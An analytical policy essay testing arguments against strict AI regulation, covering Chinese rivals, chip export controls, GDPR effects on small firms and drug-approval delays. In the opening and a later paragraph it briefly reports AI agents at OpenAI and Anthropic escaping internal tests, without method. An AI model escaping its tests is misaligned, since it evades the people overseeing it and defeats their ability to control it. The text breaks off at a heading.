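In some ways China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. But much of the assessment concerns political content, and the measures exempt research and models not offered to the public in mainland China, so they would hardly have applied to the kind of internal test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. A separate framework that Chinese standards officials published in September 2025 discusses the risks of people losing control of AI and of AI helping people make weapons, but companies don't have to follow it.

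Moonshot, a Chinese developer, provided a more direct test of the premise in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data before publishing the weights, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) connects the decision to growing fears about AI-powered attacks. Moonshot therefore gave up some capability to limit misuse, which a completely careless rival wouldn't do.

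However, the previous model had scored 33 percent on the test. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Moonshot then published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can retrain the model on what Moonshot left out. The premise looks right on this point, since American companies usually keep their most capable models on their own servers, where they can refuse a request or cut off a customer.

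AI companies differ in how carefully they handle safety, even within one country. In its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C-plus each, xAI and Meta a D each, and the three Chinese developers it graded a D or a D-minus. By these grades, if a rule slowed Anthropic and xAI overtook it, safety would suffer about as much as if DeepSeek overtook it. A rule that covered all American developers would reduce the risk of xAI gaining ground this way. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which may disadvantage Chinese ones. But a lack of disclosure could also make Chinese companies look safer than they are. The known escapes of the summer happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a Chinese company might have had similar incidents and told nobody.

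### American export controls on chips

Critics also argue that policies meant to slow a rival can backfire. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Critics predicted that the controls would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies on. He isn't neutral, because Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but he explained clearly how they could backfire. Customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use their money to improve.

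Huawei did grow. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that it had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026, and it is now expected to make that many in a single year. It is unclear how much of this growth the controls caused, because Beijing had been subsidizing chipmakers for years before 2022.

Whether an export ban helps foreign rivals depends on what it covers. A ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei more customers, as Huang said, but a ban on selling the manufacturing machines and high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need makes it harder for Huawei to serve them. At the moment, Huawei seems to be limited more by supply than by demand. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects Chinese memory production to expand and the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, after which it expects weaker chips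 to become the larger obstacle.

A rough calculation shows how much of the controls' effect these reactions might have cancelled. Suppose that without controls China would have bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, roughly its share of Nvidia's data center sales before 2022. By Somala and Bye's figures, that would be nearly 4 million H100-equivalents this year. Huawei's whole output is about 0.75 million. China also rents capacity in foreign data centers, equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *South China Morning Post*. Even if the controls caused all of Huawei's production and all of the renting, the offset share would be a little under 0.5. Smuggled chips would raise it, but nobody has a reliable count of them. The share could also rise because the ServerNews report forecasts that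 rented capacity will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

By this estimate, the controls have reduced China's computing power, and the prediction that they would backfire completely has not come true so far. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar argument for keeping the controls. It calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

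It is much less clear that the controls have held back Chinese models. China trails by months, though a country with so much less computing power might be expected to trail by years. One reason is that its developers have used American technology anyway. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay on Huawei, lists three routes: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and distillation. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Parekh writes that in November Washington and the American companies moved to block all three routes.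 If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that will be evidence that the routes mattered.

People also disagree about how far Chinese chips can replace American ones in training, which is more demanding than running a finished model. Epoch AI predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Both can be true if developers use Chinese chips only when they can't get better ones. But Huang's prediction was about the long run, and it will have been correct if the controls produce a strong competitor to Nvidia in the 2030s.

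### Recombinant DNA

Americans had a similar argument about biology in the 1970s. Scientists had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. Scientists voluntarily paused some experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines prohibited certain experiments and required special laboratories for others. Opponents warned that strict rules would send the research abroad.

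In one famous case the research did go abroad, as Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which the guidelines allowed only in a laboratory of the highest security. In September 1978 the team took its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, but the experiment failed because the samples were contaminated with rat DNA. That same month the California company Genentech announced that it had used bacteria to make human insulin. Its partners had built the gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, and the guidelines were much more lenient about synthetic genes.

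The larger prediction was wrong. In *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States led the world in commercial biotechnology, with Japan as its most likely challenger. All three premises were weak. The guidelines delayed most work only modestly, and NIH began to relax them substantially within three years. American universities started with a strong lead. Britain and other countries adopted their own controls, so no careless rival was ready to take over.

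This doesn't show that strict rules are harmless. NIH relaxed the guidelines because the feared accidents hadn't happened and scientists kept pressing for changes. If the agency had kept the 1976 version for twenty years, the critics might have been right. America also had plenty of research money and investors willing to back new companies, which would have helped it under almost any rules.

### Stem cells

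The effect on stem cell research has been properly measured. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The restriction was based on ethics rather than safety, and scientists could continue with private or state money, but it raised the same fear that American research would fall behind.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates what American scientists would have published without the restriction. A simple count of papers would have been misleading, because the field was new and publications were increasing almost everywhere. The study instead compares papers that built on the field's founding discoveries with papers that built on other discoveries of similar age. American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the estimated level, mostly in 2001–03, and then the United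 States largely caught up. Researchers at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners led the recovery, which suggests that scientists with fewer connections had a harder time getting around the rule.

Critics were right that the restriction would set American research back, but the damage didn't last. That recovery shouldn't reassure AI policymakers much, because a slump of two or three years was tolerable only when the country was competing for a share of a slowly maturing science. With a lead of three to eight months in AI, a slump that long would let a rival overtake American developers well before they recovered. To leave the lead intact, an AI rule would have to cause a far smaller delay than the stem-cell policy did.

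### When rivals agree to slow down

If American and Chinese developers both accept a four-month delay, however, a three-month lead is still three months. The rule can then cause a long delay without putting the less careful developer in front.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem among American companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone slow down. In September Altman talked to his staff about a joint pause, but Siddiqui notes that getting competitors to agree might be difficult. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits in November, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts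 text. OpenAI's proposal would require a developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold, but it doesn't specify the exact thresholds.

An agreement protects the lead only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and stops, but China secretly continues. If American intelligence discovers this within three months and American developers restart immediately, they will still be ahead. Any American cheating would put China further behind, so China has reason to demand stricter checks. Perplexity would be hard for a foreign government to check, since only the developer can run the test on its unreleased models. Computing capacity is easier to see from outside, but the upper end of Cottier and Bye's estimate for a single data center is almost four times the lower end.

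The two governments are still far from an agreement of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's November report on the summit.

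None of this obliges a developer in either country to slow down, so the argument about rivals is almost as strong an objection to a strict American law as it was before the talks. The incident channel could still be useful, because a country gives up very little of its lead by warning the other about a dangerous model. An agreement with real limits would also need domestic laws to enforce it. Congress could pass something like the SAFE AI Act and make it take full effect only when China accepts comparable limits. American negotiators would then have something to offer, and American developers wouldn't have to slow down alone.

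## Testing the claim that large companies will gain over small ones

Even if China accepted the same limits on AI as the United States, American companies would not all bear the cost equally. Critics often predict that the largest companies will gain at the expense of small ones. This is a jeopardy claim, because a rule could reduce catastrophic risk and still leave fewer companies in the market, with higher prices and more power for those that remain.

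One reason to expect large companies to gain over small ones is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to read the statute and write a safety framework whether it has ten customers or ten million. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 20 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million and 0.02 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. If both had been keeping 15 percent of their revenue as profit, the small one now loses money and the large one's profit margin barely changes. The argument is strongest for companies that don't exist yet. A founder has to pay for compliance before earning anything and without knowing how regulators will interpret the law, while investors can put their money elsewhere. Nobody counts the companies that never start, and the established ones face fewer challengers every year.

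The other reason is that large companies help to write the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this idea to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Suppose a rule keeps out new competitors and lets five companies charge 300 million people an extra $2 a year. Each person loses too little to bother writing to a legislator, while each company gains $120 million a year and can afford full-time lobbyists. This can happen without corruption, because lawmakers who want a workable standard will ask the people with the most experience and may end up requiring what the largest companies already do. Meeting that standard would cost those companies almost nothing but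 a newcomer a great deal.

### Website suppliers after the GDPR

Most of the recent evidence on fixed costs comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. Under it, companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use the personal data of people in the EU, and regulators can fine them up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue. The GDPR has no general exemption for small companies, so it shows what can happen when a rule covers small companies as well as large ones.

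Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They used software to open the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded which suppliers each page contacted. They did this once just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018.

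One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, and sites tended to keep the biggest ones. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Johnson and his co-authors measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose by 17 percent for all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and by 25 percent for advertising suppliers, from 348 to 436. Both markets still had many suppliers. Google and Facebook accounted for the rise in the overall index, which fell by 6 percent when they were excluded.

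By the end of 2018 the number of suppliers and the overall index were back where they had started, although advertising remained 6.3 percent more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have returned to their old habits when they saw no fines. The first week might therefore be a better guide to the effects of an enforced rule than the later recovery, which supporters of regulation could take as a sign that the harm to competition was temporary.

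The study has no control group, since websites outside Europe must also follow the GDPR if they target Europeans, and it has only one scan from before the deadline. That makes the figures for December much less reliable than those for the first week. Three-quarters of the initial drop happened within days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of a cause other than the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues measured how many websites each supplier reached but had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

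The small suppliers apparently lost ground because their customers dropped them. Website owners who worry about fines may feel safer with a well-known supplier, even if a smaller one complies just as well. Exempting small companies from a rule would reduce their own compliance costs, but it wouldn't necessarily stop customers from leaving.

### Apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but around 600,000 did so in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, the store had lost about a third of its apps. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

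The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, so most people would hardly have missed them. The apps that never appeared may be a bigger loss. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how people choose among apps to estimate that the long-run loss of new apps would reduce the benefit to users by 32 percent.

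Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the apps. In late 2017 the company announced that developers would have to update old apps or have them removed, and it was also removing copies and apps that broke its privacy rules. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store showed no comparable drop in 2018. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store on a single day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Europe also provided less than 18 percent of the store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law eliminated a third of its apps.

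Janßen and colleagues considered some of Google's earlier purges but concluded that they came at the wrong time to explain the departures. They also pointed out that apps which asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps which didn't. The GDPR could explain this pattern, but so could a purge by Google of apps that broke its privacy rules. Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left, compared with between 37.7 and 50 percent of those from each of six countries outside the EU, so either the law drove out apps almost everywhere or something else did.

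The evidence on new apps is better, because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google had no control. But the decline began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law, or perhaps because they were losing interest in a crowded market. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR probably eliminated some apps, but the evidence is much too weak to claim that it eliminated a third of them. The study also compares apps rather than companies, and a large company can own many unpopular apps.

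### Venture investment

Startups need investment to compete with large companies like Google. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investments in European and American technology startups before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent. First-round deals, which help new companies get started, fell by 17.8 percent. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that deals for companies up to three years old fell by 30.3 percent, and that the effects were largest in the first six months.

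The comparison with America may exaggerate Europe's loss. If investors had moved five of every 100 European deals to the United States, Europe would have lost five deals but the gap between them would have grown by ten. Jia, Jin and Wagman found a similar decline when they compared Europe with countries other than the United States, which makes this less of a worry. Anything else that hurt European startups after May 2018 would also look like an effect of the GDPR. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, warns that many studies of the law have this weakness.

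Deals with foreign investors fell by 22.2 percent, while deals with investors from the startup's own country fell by 12.1 percent. A startup pays the same to comply whoever funds it, so compliance costs alone can't explain the difference. Foreign investors may have been less sure how European regulators would apply the law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors also became less likely to lead deals in Europe. If uncertainty was the problem, lawmakers could reduce it by making the rules clearer, without weakening them.

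*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) offers the most direct comparison of large and small companies. It compared companies that sold more to Europeans with those that sold less. Profits fell by 8 percent at companies exposed to the GDPR and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and also concluded that compliance costs fell disproportionately on smaller firms.

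One exception is *Data rule hanging over platform competition* (Yang, 2025), which found that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies until 2020, after which the effect became very weak. The French data regulator, CNIL (2025), considers the law's effect on the whole economy impossible to assess yet. CNIL enforces the GDPR and so has a reason to doubt that the law does much economic harm, but it is right that losses in one industry may be gains in another. The evidence that the GDPR harmed small technology companies is still fairly strong.

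### Drug companies after 1962

In 1962 Congress amended drug law to require companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. A clinical trial costs a small company about as much as it costs a large company, so if fixed costs favor large companies in any industry, they should do so in the drug industry.

*Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), by Henry Grabowski and John Vernon, compares the periods before and after the amendments. Fewer than half as many companies introduced new drugs in 1967–71 as in 1957–61. The top four companies' share of innovation rose from less than half to about three-fifths, although the top four's share of all drug sales hardly changed. The total number of new drugs also fell steeply, for reasons that economists dispute. This fall may explain part of the concentration in innovation, because fewer drugs will usually come from fewer companies.

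In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that regulation severely reduced the research productivity of small drug companies but had much less effect on the largest ones, which also sold more because they faced less competition. Critics of AI rules predict the same result, and the finding suggests that a rule can leave large companies better off even though they have to obey it too.

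Small companies returned to drug development from the 1980s, when many biotechnology startups discovered new drugs and sold or licensed them to large companies, which could pay for the final trials. But this made the startups dependent on those companies. The drug amendments are a reasonable guide to how the MONITOR Act's approval requirement might affect small AI developers, if it covered them, but not to the effects of SB 53.

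### Exempting small companies

Lawmakers can protect small companies by setting a threshold below which a law doesn't apply, but this gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The best-known study of this problem is *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen. In France, many labor laws apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must, for example, set up a works council and share profits with staff. There are normally slightly fewer companies at each larger size, but in French data from 1995 to 2007 there was a bulge of companies with just under 50 employees and a sudden drop at 50.

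Garicano and his co-authors estimated the cost of the laws from the size of the bulge, since a company would stay small only if growing cost it more. They estimated that the laws cost companies the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would. The total loss came to 3.4 percent of GDP if French wages couldn't easily fall, or 1.3 percent if they could. Much of this loss came from productive companies not growing and workers losing jobs.

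Some of the bulge may not be real. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared tax forms, on which companies state their own size, with payroll records. They found that many companies that reported 49 employees had more. If companies were lying about their size, the threshold did less damage to growth than the bulge suggests, but it also protected fewer workers.

A rule with a threshold may also favor small companies over large ones, because a company below the threshold avoids the cost of complying while its larger competitors pay it.

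### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act cost small developers

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup with $10 million in revenue doesn't have to write a safety framework under either law. It is also unlikely to reach the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, because training a model of that size would take about 70 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. If a well-funded startup with little revenue did train such a model, SB 53 would still require it to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, but would exempt it from the heavier duties. SB 53 counts only the computing power that the developer uses, so it doesn't cover a startup that adapts someone else's large model.

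There is little good evidence on compliance costs. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart, who had also criticized SB 1047, asked several AI models how long a developer would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. Their first-year estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, the upper estimate comes to $560,000. This is a rough guess, and it covers paperwork but not the safety work a company would do only because of the law. The table therefore includes two higher costs.

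| Developer's annual revenue | If compliance costs $560,000 | If it costs $2 million | If it costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (below the threshold) | 5.6% | 20% | 200% |
| $500 million | 0.11% | 0.4% | 4% |
| $50 billion | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.04% |

The top row shows what small developers would pay if the laws had no threshold. Above the threshold, a fixed cost is still a hundred times as large a share of revenue for a $500 million developer as for a $50 billion one. A cost of $560,000 hardly matters, but a cost of $20 million could discourage a mid-sized developer from competing with OpenAI.

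The same reasoning shows when developers would try to keep their revenue below the $500 million threshold. Suppose a developer keeps a fifth of any additional revenue as profit. If crossing the threshold costs $560,000 a year, the developer recovers this once its revenue reaches about $503 million, so it has almost no reason to limit its growth. If crossing costs $50 million a year, as it might under a much stricter law, the developer would be better off staying just below the threshold unless it expected its revenue to exceed $750 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in a few months, so even the stricter law would mostly discourage growth at slower-growing companies.

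Developers could more easily stay below the computing threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations would be almost as capable as one trained with 10^26, and SB 53 wouldn't apply to it. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models just under the threshold, but developers often keep their computing totals secret, and outside estimates are too rough to show which side of the threshold such a model is on.

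The laws may still indirectly affect the small companies they exempt. Many startups build products on a large developer's model, and the developer could pass on its compliance costs, require customers to report incidents, or delay a model they need. The cost passed on should be tiny, since $560,000 is a negligible part of a large developer's expenses. A long delay would be more serious, especially for a startup that depends on one supplier.

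Customers could also demand from small developers what the law requires of large ones. A hospital choosing an AI model may prefer a company with a published safety framework and an outside audit, just as websites kept Google as a supplier after the GDPR. An exempt startup would then have to pay for both or lose the sale. Researchers could check for this by comparing hospitals' and banks' purchasing requirements before and after the laws took effect. Some small companies would benefit by doing the audits. In the study of website suppliers, the use of privacy-compliance services more than doubled by the end of 2018, though from a very low level.

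### Did large companies support the rules?

If large AI companies thought they would gain from regulation, we might expect them to ask for it. OpenAI's Sam Altman did so in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Critics suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out.

But when California considered SB 1047 the following year, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after the legislature amended it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, said that the opposition of three of the biggest companies proved the capture theory "exactly wrong". Their opposition is good evidence that they had not designed the bill to help themselves, but it doesn't show that the bill would have left small companies better able to compete.

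Suppose a large company makes $100 million a year in profit and its only competitor makes $5 million. A rule that costs each of them $10 million a year drives the small company out, and the large one takes over its customers and its $5 million profit. The large company's profit still falls to $95 million, so it opposes the rule. If the small company would otherwise have grown and taken $30 million of the large one's profit, the rule would make the large company better off in the long run. Its executives might still oppose the rule, because they are certain of the $10 million cost but not of whether the competitor would grow.

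Companies may also oppose a law because they expect a weaker one if it fails, dislike one provision, or misjudge its effects. Large drug companies fought Senator Estes Kefauver's legislation before it became the 1962 amendments, mainly over prices and patents, yet by Thomas's account the largest companies later benefited. MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025) reports that Amazon sponsored a study that criticized the GDPR for cutting the profits of small and medium-sized businesses. If most of the research is right, the law hurt Amazon's smaller competitors more than it hurt Amazon. But Amazon had also received one of the largest GDPR fines, so it could have had good reason to oppose the law even if it gained market share.

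Support for a rule is just as ambiguous. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company already published a safety framework, so the law would require little change from it but would force less careful competitors to publish one too. Anthropic may have supported the law for that reason, because it believed the law would make AI safer, or both. Either way, SB 53 burdens Anthropic's large competitors most, since small developers are mostly exempt.

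A more useful test is to look at which provisions companies asked for and whether they got them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. This supports the idea that large companies shape rules, and it is a reason to worry that the law will achieve too little, but a weaker rule doesn't in itself put small companies at a disadvantage.

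Other requests could have hurt small companies. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objected that SB 53 focused on large developers and left out others whose models might also be dangerous. Lawmakers could have met this objection by extending the duties to smaller developers, but they raised the revenue threshold instead. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to federal or European arrangements. This would have saved OpenAI some paperwork but would not have helped small developers without such arrangements.

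### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe as large as those SB 53 covers, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

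Anthropic's draft would let developers pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would need no license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Stanciuc also cites Shakeel Hashim, who compared the draft with the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and judged Anthropic's draft weaker on evaluators and on blocking models.

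This is the clearest case so far of a large AI company trying to write the rules for its own industry. But most of what critics objected to would help every large developer, including Anthropic's competitors, by making the government less able to stop them. Cheap, unlicensed evaluators would make it easier for smaller developers to comply. The draft is therefore better evidence that companies will try to weaken safety rules than that they will use them to keep small competitors out.

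The attempt also met resistance, and within days of the leak Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Most lobbying drafts never leak, so the public can't count on seeing the next one. Legislators could publish the text that companies send them, which would let smaller developers object before a bill becomes law.

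## Testing the claim that benefits will be lost or delayed

A rule that treats every company alike can still delay a useful product or keep it from the public altogether. Of the jeopardy claims critics make, this one is most often at least partly right. An engineer who spends a week writing an incident report for California isn't spending it on the product, so SB 53 will almost certainly delay or prevent some benefit. To turn this into an argument against the law, a critic has to estimate the size of the loss and compare it with the harm the law prevents.

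### Weighing a delay against an accident

Suppose a rule delays a new AI model by three months for extra testing. If the model would be worth $8 billion a year more to its users than existing models, the delay costs $2 billion. Suppose also that a serious accident with the model would do $100 billion of harm, and that the testing halves the probability of such an accident. If that probability is p without the rule, the testing reduces the expected harm by ½ × p × $100 billion.

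| Probability of an accident without the rule | Expected harm avoided | Benefit delayed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.05 billion | $2 billion | Loss of $1.95 billion |
| 1% | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | Loss of $1.5 billion |
| 4% | $2 billion | $2 billion | None |
| 10% | $5 billion | $2 billion | Gain of $3 billion |

Two people could agree on everything else and still disagree about the rule because one puts the probability at 1 percent and the other at 10. Past accidents can't show who is right if none has been this serious. But the calculation at least lets them see what they disagree about, and it requires both of them to count the benefits lost or delayed as well as the harm prevented.

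The lost benefit is also easy to exaggerate. People can keep using older models while they wait, so they miss only the improvement. They would lose all of a product's benefits if a rule stopped it altogether, but only three months of them if the rule delayed it by three months.

### New medicines after 1962

The best-measured losses come from drug regulation. From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency didn't object within 60 days. The 1962 amendments also made companies prove that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials, and effectively removed the 60-day limit. These changes seem to have hurt small drug companies most.

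Sam Peltzman, who later wrote the study of car safety, estimated the effect in 1973. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports his main result, that the amendments cut new drugs from 41 a year to 16. Peltzman thought the net cost to consumers was comparable to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

One reply was that the missing drugs were mostly ineffective, and that the amendments were supposed to remove such drugs. Peltzman had checked this against ratings by hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association. Ineffective drugs seemed to make up less than a tenth of new drugs both before and after 1962. Mulligan adds that sales of new drugs held up no better after the FDA began certifying that they worked.

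Peltzman's counterfactual was easier to attack. He used the demand for medicines in 1948–62 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, and blamed the amendments for the whole shortfall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed out that other things had changed too. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, and the scandal made companies and doctors wary of new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott said riskier drugs would have become rarer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Scientists might also have made the easy discoveries already, and better methods of detecting side effects had made testing more expensive.

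Comparing the United States with Britain is one way to separate these causes. British companies had access to the same science and lived through the same scandal, but they didn't have to prove their drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. If American productivity would have fallen threefold without the amendments, as Britain's did, then the amendments roughly halved the productivity that remained. In their more detailed estimates, Grabowski and colleagues found that regulation had multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase.

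These estimates were designed to be low. British companies also sold drugs in America, so the amendments probably caused some of the British decline, and Britain began its own safety reviews in 1963. However, the British figures from before the change cover only two years. Peltzman seems to have been right that the amendments deprived patients of many new drugs, but wrong to blame them for the whole decline.

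The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, so supporters of the amendments cannot credit them with preventing a disaster there.

### Faster review after 1992

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to review nine out of ten applications within six months for the most important drugs and within 12 months, later ten, for the others. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before this law to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. Companies still had to prove that their drugs worked, so much of the earlier delay must have come from how the FDA handled applications rather than from the requirement itself.

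Researchers disagree about whether faster review made drugs less safe. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. Faster review might explain the difference, but the newer drugs may have been riskier for other reasons, or the FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings.

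*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) avoided some of these problems by comparing drugs approved under the deadlines with one another. The FDA was rushing to finish on time. If one of the most important drugs was still under review, the agency was about eight times as likely to approve it in the sixth month as in the fourth. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a serious new warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The sample contained only 337 drugs, and withdrawals are rare. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) replied that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. With the errors corrected and those explanations included, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

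If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the danger comes from hurrying at the end of a review, which is a reason to give regulators enough staff as well as a deadline. Faster review may still have been worth the loss of safety. Philipson and Sun estimated that it produced benefits of $18 billion to $31 billion and that the loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even with the smallest benefit and the largest cost, the net gain is $1.4 billion.

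A delay is hardest to justify when the regulator has little left to learn. Generic drugs are copies of medicines that patients have already taken for years, yet in 2015 the FDA took a median of 42 months to approve one. According to Mulligan, the agency found that generics sold for only 6 percent less than the branded drug when there was one generic on the market, but for 48 percent less when there were two. Patients were therefore paying a lot for a delay that gave them little protection. He also warns that people who can't get an approved treatment may turn to unproven ones outside the FDA's control. Similarly, someone waiting for a carefully tested AI model might use one from a careless competitor.

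### Nuclear power

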